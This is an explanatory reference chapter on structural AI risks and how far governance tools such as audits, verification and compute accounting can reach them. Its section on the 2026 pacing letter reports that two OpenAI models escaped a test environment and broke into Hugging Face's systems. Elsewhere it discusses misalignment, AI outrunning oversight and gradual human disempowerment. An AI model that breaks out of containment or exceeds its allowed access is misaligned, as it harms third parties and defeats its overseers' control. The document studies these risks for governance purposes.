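# Which structural AI risks technical governance tools can reach

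## Structural risk and the tools of technical governance

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that arise from competition, incentives and the combined choices of many people, rather than from a single bad actor or faulty machine. Technical AI governance is a young field that develops methods for making, checking and enforcing rules about AI, such as measuring how much computing power a company uses or tracing an automated purchase to the person behind it. Researchers disagree about how much these methods can do about structural risks.

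The idea of structural risk goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. A fraudster who uses AI to fake a voice recording and trick people out of money is an example of misuse. A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone is an example of an accident. In each case, the harm probably wouldn't have happened if one person had acted differently, either the fraudster or an engineer who could have been more careful.

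Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this looks only at the last link in a causal chain. They pointed to the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn defensive moves into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as designed. In situations like this, the level of risk stays about the same even if one agent behaves differently. They suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

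Structural risk means harm that arises from the interaction of many actors and incentives, and that changing one person or one AI system would not have prevented. Google DeepMind has since adopted a similar definition. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described it more loosely as a problem in the structure, where no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. A harm can fit the first definition but not Shah's, because people can behave badly under pressures that would have led their replacements to do the same.

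The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is an example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, which had looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one could make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. In this case, an existing structure shaped what people did with AI, but AI can also change the structure. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI.

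So the categories overlap, and the Uber crash belongs in two of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar three-way split (misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which come from widespread deployment) and warns that a risk may fall into more than one category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that systemic risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly. This matters for engineers because a perfectly obedient model could still contribute to the harm.

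### Four structural risks in outline

Racing occurs when developers or states move faster and less carefully than each would choose to if the others slowed down too. A developer that spends another month on testing loses customers or the strategic lead to rivals that skip the month. Each therefore trims its testing, sees the others do the same, and trims again. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) defines the outcome as a higher risk that the competitors release unsafe and error-prone systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, records the expectation that market pressure will push firms to release models that they privately think will probably cause harm.

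Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting economic, political or military control through AI. This can happen lawfully. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, takes from Zingales the argument that a firm that dominates its market has both the money and the motive to buy political influence, which then protects its dominance. Power can also become concentrated when AI replaces people who could refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on others today, since armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. If AI can do that work, a ruler no longer needs their consent. A coup is a deliberate act and so a kind of misuse, but the structural part of the risk is that AI has already replaced the people whose refusal might have stopped it.

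Epistemic erosion is a decline in people's ability to form sound beliefs, judge sources and reason together. Nobody can check everything personally, so people rely on what scientists, journalists and other experts tell them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI systems to take over more of that role, and warn that badly designed ones could cause "cognitive deskilling", the weakening of mental skills that people stop practising. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how the effects of one person's reliance on AI can spread through a group. In its example, a philosophy student asks an AI system to explain Kant and feels that she has understood him independently. She repeats its arguments to classmates, who take them for hers, and over time she loses confidence in her ability to reason for herself. As the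 group adopts the AI system's way of arguing, its discussions become more uniform.

Gradual disempowerment is humanity's slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, and it can happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these three systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Competition rewards delegating tasks and decisions to AI, whether or not a person still formally approves them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Losing influence in one area also makes losses elsewhere harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and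 opinion.

### What technical governance covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) gives the fullest overview of the field. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, and leaves out work that aims directly at making AI systems safer. Under this definition, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, while proving to a customer that the model answering her is the one that passed an outside audit is governance work. An earlier essay, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, made much the same case for technical work that mainly helps norms, laws and agreements succeed.

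According to Reuel and colleagues, technical governance tools can identify where someone needs to intervene, inform the choice between policies, and improve the options by making rules enforceable. The first two uses supply information, which a government or company may or may not act on.

The map has two axes. One lists targets, the parts of AI that people might want to govern: data, compute (the hardware and computing power behind AI), models and algorithms, and deployment, meaning the use of AI systems in real settings. The other lists six capacities:

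- assessment, the ability to evaluate systems, including their effects on society;
- access, the ability of outsiders to interact with systems and obtain relevant data without unacceptable costs to privacy;
- verification, the ability to check claims about how a system was built and how it behaves;
- security, the protection of a system's components against unauthorised access, use or tampering;
- operationalization, the translation of laws and principles into concrete technical procedures and standards;
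- ecosystem monitoring, the study of how AI development, its applications and their impacts are changing.

Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Finding out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while checking a developer's claim that it trained the model on a particular dataset is verification.

Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply to all the targets, so the remaining four capacities and the four targets form a grid. The grid comes from Reuel and colleagues, and this reference's own placement of the four tools in it is approximate.

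| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Auditing | Compute accounting | Auditing, agent infrastructure | Auditing |
| Access | Auditing | – | Auditing | Auditing, agent infrastructure |
| Verification | Verification | Verification, compute accounting | Verification | Verification, auditing |
| Security | – | – | – | – |

Verification appears here both as a row and as a tool. As a tool, it means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its computing use is true without having to trust whoever makes the claim. Removing the need for trust is the hardest part, because a rival state or competing company has good reason to doubt an assurance offered without evidence.

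Compute accounting records who uses computing power, how much they use and what they use it for. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute suits this better than data or algorithms do. Advanced AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, their output can be counted, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues also distinguish three things compute policy might provide: visibility (seeing what developers do), allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement. A record of computing use provides only visibility unless somebody also uses it for allocation or enforcement. Even the record may be harder to obtain than lawmakers suppose. *Hardware-Level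 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main policy instruments assume, without demonstrating, that hardware and compute controls are technically feasible.

Auditing draws on several capacities at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of the most advanced developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to information the developers do not publish.

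Agent infrastructure is the hardest to place in the grid. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out actions, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as shared technical systems outside the agents that attribute actions to somebody, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make traffic safer by changing the road rather than training the driver. The closest entries in the grid are methods for tracing an outcome to a particular agent, which fall under assessment, and access to the logs of what users and systems did. Tools for undoing an agent's actions are closer to operationalization, where Reuel and colleagues put the correction of flaws after release. Chan and colleagues set aside "more diffuse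 potential impacts, such as widespread unemployment" to keep their scope manageable.

None of the four tools appears in the security row because none is mainly meant to block an action. That row does include enforcing limits on how people use chips, one of the few entries on the map that would directly stop somebody from doing something. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes alone for complex social problems, and note that hardware built to monitor large AI projects could also be used to spy on ordinary users.

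### A test of reach

A tool can produce excellent information about a risk while everyone carries on as before. The test that the following chapters apply, which is this reference's own and not an established standard, asks whether four conditions hold:

1. There is something to observe.
2. There is an actor to whom somebody can attribute it.
3. A standard says what counts as a breach.
4. Someone is able and willing to respond.

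A tool constrains a risk only when all four conditions hold. If there is something to observe but any other condition fails, the tool only reveals the risk. If there is nothing to observe, it neither reveals nor constrains the risk.

The closest precedent for the test is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of what new AI norms and institutions would need: a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish those who cross them. The test lists attribution separately because structural harms, by definition, have many contributors. Engineers can build only some of what the test requires. A better sensor helps with observation and perhaps attribution, but standards and responses usually come from law and politics. The same tool may therefore constrain companies within one country but only reveal what happens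 between countries, where, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, no overarching authority exists.

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that better measurement makes better governance possible, and gives two examples from climate policy. Satellite imaging made methane leaks from oil and gas sites visible and tied each leak to a specific operator. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union requires satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. This case meets all four conditions. The long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere meets only the first, because it measures a global total and does not attribute emissions to anyone. Steinhardt nonetheless counts it among the foundations of modern climate policy, so a tool that only reveals a risk can still be useful.

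His essay also shows where the test is too narrow. Solar and wind power cut emissions without anyone having to catch a polluter, because they became the better buy. A governance tool could work the same way if it made careful conduct cheap enough, for example by automating safety evaluations that now take months of skilled labour. The responder in the fourth condition need not be a regulator either. Standardised fuel-efficiency ratings, for example, put pressure on carmakers through their customers.

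Misuse passes the test most easily. Suppose a customer asks a commercial chatbot for help building a weapon. The provider can observe the request because it goes through the provider's own computers, and Reuel and colleagues discuss ways to detect requests for capabilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses. The provider can tie the customer's account to a person if it checks identities. Its terms of use, and often the criminal law, define what counts as a breach. The provider can refuse, restrict the user or withdraw the feature, and it has reason to, since it does not want its product to be used in an attack.

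Each condition can still fail in practice. Some users disguise a malicious request as a legitimate one, and a security professional may ask for the same help as a criminal, which makes the standard less clear. Reuel and colleagues suggest that providers could require proof of a profession before unlocking certain capabilities. The first condition fails when a customer runs an openly released model on a private machine, because the provider never sees the request.

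## Whether structural risk belongs to technical work: two views

Researchers disagree about whether engineers should work on structural risks, which don't come from a harmful request that a chatbot provider could refuse. Google DeepMind has published its reasons for leaving these risks out of its technical safety plan. Jacob Steinhardt, whose climate examples appear above, thinks engineers can change the incentives behind structural risks.

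### DeepMind's reasons for leaving structural risk out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems as capable as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee, such as burning out a power line that needed maintenance.

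Shah and colleagues' plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. They leave out structural risks because a developer would find these much harder to address. Addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, and each risk may need its own approach.

In structural risk, as Shah and colleagues describe it, no person or AI system intends the harm. Its causes build up over a long period, so people should in principle have plenty of time to counteract the harm. Deciding what would count as a solution may take a wider political discussion, and they think a single technical fix is unlikely to solve all or most of these problems.

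Their examples range widely. AI companions could draw people away from real relationships, and people whose work AI takes over could lose their sense of achievement. AI systems could gradually take on so many political and economic responsibilities that humanity loses control. If everybody consulted the same AI assistant about moral decisions, society's values could become fixed. AI could also upset the balance of attack and defence between states by making attacks easier to deny. A single fix is hard to imagine, because a tool for tracing attacks would not help somebody who feels useless at work, but there could still be a separate tool for each problem.

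Misalignment is easier for engineers to study because the paper defines it as coming from the way a developer specified and trained the model, so researchers can look for it in the model itself. To study misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they also have to look at how people use the system. But this can't be the whole reason for the boundary, since the plan does cover misuse. A developer can act on misuse because it controls who has access to its model and can monitor what users ask for. It has no similar control over its competitors, or over a government that wants to automate its civil service. The boundary therefore seems to depend on what one company can do, even though engineering in general can do more.

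The claim that people will have plenty of time is the weakest part of the argument. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and speed up its own development, leaving "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to new problems. Institutions might then adopt AI faster than politicians can debate the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that losing influence in one area makes losses elsewhere harder to resist. If so, people could see the problem coming and still lack the power to stop it.

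DeepMind's boundary leaves room for technical help, because Shah and colleagues point out that better alignment techniques would make solutions to structural risks easier to carry out. For example, a legislature might require AI companions to encourage their users to keep seeing friends. Nobody could turn that rule into an exact formula, but a developer with good alignment techniques could train a model to follow it reasonably well. The legislature would still have to decide to adopt the rule.

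Shah and colleagues also describe technical work as "only half of the picture" and governance as "equally if not more important". If one developer protects its model against misuse and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. If an incautious developer races ahead, the others may not achieve much by holding back. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, co-wrote the paper, so unfamiliarity hardly explains the omission.

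### Where newer company documents draw the line

DeepMind's safety team still leaves structural risk out of its technical work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision. They describe projects on monitoring models' reasoning, training models to behave well and understanding their internal workings, but none on structural risk. Some of their colleagues elsewhere in DeepMind do treat structural risk as technical work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose rules for markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

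Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model needs extra protection. It has levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, but none for structural risk. It mentions structural risk only as something that a model skilled at AI research could make worse.

One provision could itself contribute to a structural risk. When Google decides whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe to release, it may consider what other public models can already do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk. This makes sense for one company, because an attacker could use a competitor's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can use earlier poorly protected releases to justify another. Every company could follow its own rules while protection across the industry got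 worse. Google accepts that its safeguards will effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

OpenAI draws its line with a list of criteria. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a risk only if all of the following hold:

- there is a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm;
- tests of the model can closely track the danger;
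- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Gradual disempowerment could meet the last criterion, because people might be unable to reverse it. It is less likely to meet the second, because the danger depends on how many institutions hand their decisions to AI, and nobody can find that out by testing a model. Of the risks OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement is the closest to a structural risk. OpenAI worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that oversight fails to keep up.

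OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still concentrates on containing models and protecting against misuse and misalignment. The company's public policy agenda covers some wider effects of AI, including job transitions, AI literacy and deepfakes (OpenAI, 2026).

The same gap appears outside the companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers controls for AI agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It acknowledges that even if developers satisfied the principles behind those controls, risks could still spread through society to people who had nothing to do with the agent.

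### How measurement and lower costs can change incentives

Reuel and colleagues think that technical work can identify where to intervene, inform the choice between policies and make rules enforceable. For example, a government might worry that developers are cutting their safety testing short. Records of how long each company tests its models would show whether testing is getting shorter. Experiments could show which tests find the most faults, so the government knows which ones to require. A way to prove that the released model is the one the company tested would make the requirement enforceable.

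Enforcement could change the incentives themselves. A made-up example with two developers illustrates how. The numbers are one developer's gain, depending on whether it and its rival spend a month on testing:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3 | 0 |
| Developer skips testing | 4 | 1 |

A developer does better by skipping testing, whether the rival tests (4 against 3) or skips (1 against 0). Both developers therefore skip and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

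Suppose an auditor has probability *p* of catching a developer that skips testing, and a regulator then fines that developer *F*. On average, skipping brings 4 − *pF* or 1 − *pF*, so testing is the better choice whenever *pF* is greater than 1. Engineers can raise *p* by building better checks, which would allow a smaller fine. But politicians decide *F*, and if either *p* or *F* is zero, both developers will keep skipping testing.

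Steinhardt argues that engineers who want to improve AI governance can do more by building technical governance tools than by working on safety inside a company, where commercial pressure and the AI race shape leaders' priorities. He draws on examples from food safety, climate policy and the response to COVID-19. Genetic sequencing of bacteria lets investigators trace a food-poisoning outbreak to its source, so regulators can recall the right product, and cheap pasteurisation made safe milk the default. Continuous measurement of industrial carbon dioxide emissions made it possible to cap them and trade permits. COVID-19 tests showed where the virus was spreading, and cheap vaccines eased the trade-off between controlling infection and keeping the economy open.

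Steinhardt wants similar tools for AI, including cheaper safety evaluations. Companies are reluctant to show outsiders their models and training data, so he also suggests secure computing environments where auditors could run tests without being able to copy the model. He works at Transluce, which builds evaluation tools, so he has a stake in the argument.

Fuel economy, another of Steinhardt's examples, shows how much standards depend on politics as well as measurement. Regulators measure fuel economy with a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of the road, so every car takes the same test. Steinhardt credits these machines with making American fuel-economy standards possible. But Congress also needed a reason to act, and the standards needed a penalty. Congress created them in 1975, after the 1973 oil embargo had caused fuel shortages, and carmakers that fell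 short faced fines. In 2025, Congress cut the fine to zero. The rollers still work and buyers can still compare cars, but carmakers no longer pay the government for missing the standard. In the example above, this corresponds to setting *F* to zero while leaving *p* unchanged.

Milk has a similar history. By Steinhardt's own account, subsidised depots first proved there was a market for pasteurised milk, and mandatory standards later reduced typhoid outbreaks. He also admits that it is less obvious what to measure for AI. Climate scientists knew what to measure because they understood how carbon dioxide causes warming, but there is no equally clear thing to measure for gradual disempowerment.

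### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, employees of the companies in the AI race signed a short public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for tools that could slow the race. The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed within about a day.

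By one estimate, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, signatories of the open letter made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The blogger thezvi quotes these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that xAI, SpaceX's AI developer, was conspicuously missing. xAI's absence matters because a slowdown that left out one leading developer would give the others a reason to abandon it.

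OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said that its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the need for tools to pace development, so that society can prepare. Anthropic therefore sees at least one structural risk, racing, as something that people should build tools for.

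The letter's signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing AI development once AI automates it. Pacing means deliberately delaying the development of AI of a given capability. The signatories want the option to do this later and don't ask anyone to slow down now. They don't specify which tools they want.

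Signatories say that no company can slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, says that competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk. He wants developers to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally. He also thinks transparency alone won't solve an international race, so countries need agreements they can verify. His colleague Geoff Penington points to antitrust law, an obstacle engineers can't remove, which could make it difficult for rivals to agree on a slowdown.

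The signatories disagree about what to build. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam says he doesn't know what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the letter, welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but questioned how stronger oversight would solve the problem of self-improving AI.

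Anca Dragan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 plan, signed the letter. This is consistent with the plan, which covers what a single developer can do, because the letter's signatories ask for help with something no developer can do alone.

In August 2026, however, OpenAI reported that it had slowed down on its own. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered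 more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

So a company can slow down alone, at least briefly and after a scare involving its own models, but this is weak evidence that it could hold back for a year while its rivals carried on. OpenAI still wants joint action among developers, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining this with government measures that change their incentives. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks developers not to wait for governments, and to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify.

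### What a rule could specify and check

Some researchers think that governments already have enough tools to begin. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. They would start at home and extend the rules to other countries later. The rules they suggest differ in what somebody would have to check:

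| Rule | Example | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | All computing power goes to running models for customers | Whether the company is still training models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for running customers' requests and 25% for openly published safety work | How the company divides its computing power |
| A limit on using AI for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do the research, and how old they are |
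| A maximum level of risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | How dangerous the company's work is |

Rules that are easier to check are further from the real aim. Lifland and colleagues want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Their ideal rule would limit that risk, but they admit that such a limit depends on subjective judgements, which an incompetent or malicious government could get wrong or abuse. An auditor can measure shares of computing power far more objectively. But a company might obey a limit on its share and still find a faster way to build dangerous models, so Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities as well and adjust the shares. The chapter on racing covers how to check what a company's chips are doing.

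The proposed rule would also spare auditors from deciding whether a project counts as safety work, which would often be difficult because safety research can make models more capable. It would instead require the company to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results from the computing power set aside for safety. If the company used that computing power to build better models, it would be giving its discoveries to competitors. This gives it a reason to avoid doing so, without anyone having to agree on an exact definition of safety research.

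The disagreement between DeepMind's approach and Steinhardt's is about whether a structural risk contains a part that people can specify and check, and whether controlling that part would reduce the harm. Racing probably contains such a part, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on whether a company used 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers.

Other examples on DeepMind's list are harder. A regulator could count how many people ask the same AI assistant for moral advice, but nobody knows how many would be enough to fix a society's values in place, and many people would object to a government setting the limit. An official could count the decisions a government department hands over to AI. But each handover might be lawful and popular, and the official could not tell from the total which one went too far.

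## The view that the tools miss slow delegation to AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future through a long series of decisions to delegate to AI, each reasonable for whoever made it. If they are right, an official who reviewed these decisions one by one might never find one that went too far. Tools that check one company or one AI system at a time could work as intended and still miss the problem.

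### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument's first premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People have some influence over these systems through votes and purchases, and also because the systems can't run without them. A factory owner has to offer wages that attract workers. A government needs people who are healthy and educated enough to pay taxes and staff its offices. An idea spreads only if people repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

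States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. On this view, even the worst states relied on people, which left people some influence, and states that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI that could do people's work would remove this limit on how badly states can treat them.

Competition then pushes institutions to use AI. Suppose an insurer pays €40 for a person to settle a claim and €2 for an AI system to do it equally well. An insurer that keeps its staff has to charge more and loses customers to insurers that use AI. Even if its managers believe that people should make these decisions, it may go out of business after a few years. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in government, the arts and even companionship. They also expect AI to be better than people at following incentives that already cause harm. For example, a gambling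 company profits from customers who can't stop, and an AI system might find those customers faster than the company's marketing department does.

A state could become less responsive to its citizens if it relied less on their taxes. Political scientists call a country that lives largely off income from oil or other natural resources a "rentier state". Its rulers can often ignore the public because they don't need the public's taxes, and AI profits could have the same effect. In a made-up economy that produces 100 a year, 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. A 30 per cent tax on both brings in 30, of which 18 comes from wages. AI then doubles production to 200 and cuts wages to 20. The same tax now brings in 60, but only 6 of that comes from wages, so the share of tax revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 60 per cent to 10 per cent.

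The comparison with oil has limits. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. It also kept taxing wages. So oil income alone doesn't determine whether a country stays democratic. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do most of its work, and a heavily automated state might not need its citizens for that.

The obvious remedy, using politics to repair the economy, would shift the burden of protecting people's influence to politics. Voters could have the state tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, so that people would still have money and companies would still want to please them. But people's economic influence would then depend on the state, just when the state had stopped depending on their wages. AI companies could also lobby against the tax, and governments could use AI to shape voters' views of it,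 so the loss of influence would spread from one system to the next.

At the end of the process, people could no longer command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources, and nobody who still had power would need to provide them.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects individuals' loss of influence to society's, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose influence without competition, because it could be rational for a single AI system that aims at their welfare to leave them with authority in name only.

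### Why every check could come back clean

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets social housing. Auditors find that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The developer proves that the model in use is the one they audited, its computing records are in order, and a log links every decision to the system. In the first year, officials read each application before they approve the system's recommendation. Five years later they approve several hundred a day, and nobody left in the office has ever assessed an application from scratch. The council can still change the rules, but it has to rely on the system to predict the effects.

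The system followed its instructions throughout, and none of the checks was wrong. They covered accuracy, identity and computing use, while the loss of influence happened in the office that used the system. Auditors could look for that loss too. For example, the city might require some officials to decide cases unaided every month, and an auditor could easily confirm that they did. So the tools don't inherently miss delegation, but somebody has to want the rule and keep paying for it, and a council that is short of money has a good reason to drop it.

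Good tools might also speed up delegation. A city that can't tell whether an AI system is reliable may keep its housing officers as a precaution. An audit that finds the system reliable removes that reason for keeping them. That is a benefit if the main danger is a faulty system, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it also removes something that slows delegation.

### Four kinds of intervention

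Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". They do propose four kinds of intervention:

- measuring and monitoring how much influence people still have;
- preventing AI from gaining too much influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets or taxing the revenue it generates;
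- strengthening people's own influence, for example through faster democratic processes or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests;
- system-wide alignment, meaning research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests.

Measurement is the most technical of these four approaches, and a later chapter covers the proposed measures. Preventing excessive influence is mainly a job for lawmakers, though they would need technical help. For instance, a ban on AI owning assets is hard to enforce unless somebody can tell which accounts an AI system controls. Strengthening people's influence is partly technical, since engineers can build an AI delegate but can't get it admitted to a negotiation. System-wide alignment needs mathematics and computer science as well as economics and political science, and it is closer to a research programme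 than to an installable tool.

Even measuring slow delegation to AI requires first distinguishing AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, which engineers can't do alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists this distinction first among the research priorities it draws from Kulveit and colleagues' work. For example, a doctor gains from using AI to check a diagnosis but may lose influence by signing whatever it recommends, and the hospital's records could look the same in both cases.

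### Slow damage that ends in collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy and the state could keep running smoothly after people had lost control of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

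Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have ruined public debate, and states watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Household devices are easy to hack, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

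Kasirzadeh suggests central controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the banking system as a whole.

This leaves more for technical tools to do than Kulveit and colleagues' argument does. Investigators can detect many of the disruptions in her scenario, such as hacking and forged recordings, and sometimes trace them to somebody. The combined effect of the disruptions is much harder to detect. She considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and replies that recognising the complexity helps people decide what to monitor, including early signs of instability and thresholds beyond which a system might collapse. But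 she leaves others to set those thresholds, and she lists the early warning signs among the open questions. A network of watchdogs could therefore collect a lot of accurate data without knowing when to raise the alarm.

Her distinction has also influenced other work on existential risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI needs to include more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

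### The objection to techno-solutionism

Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone. They say that even solving every open problem in their survey would not "have *solved* AI governance". Many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. Some problems may depend mainly on politics, such as whether the countries that AI affects have a say in international decisions about it.

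The survey also leaves out two topics that matter a great deal for gradual disempowerment. One is governments' use of AI, through which a state would hand over its own decisions. The other is the use of AI to defend people against harm from AI, which would probably include the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues want. Progress on the survey's list could therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed. But Reuel and colleagues had to limit a very broad survey somewhere, so the omissions aren't evidence that technical work on these topics would fail.

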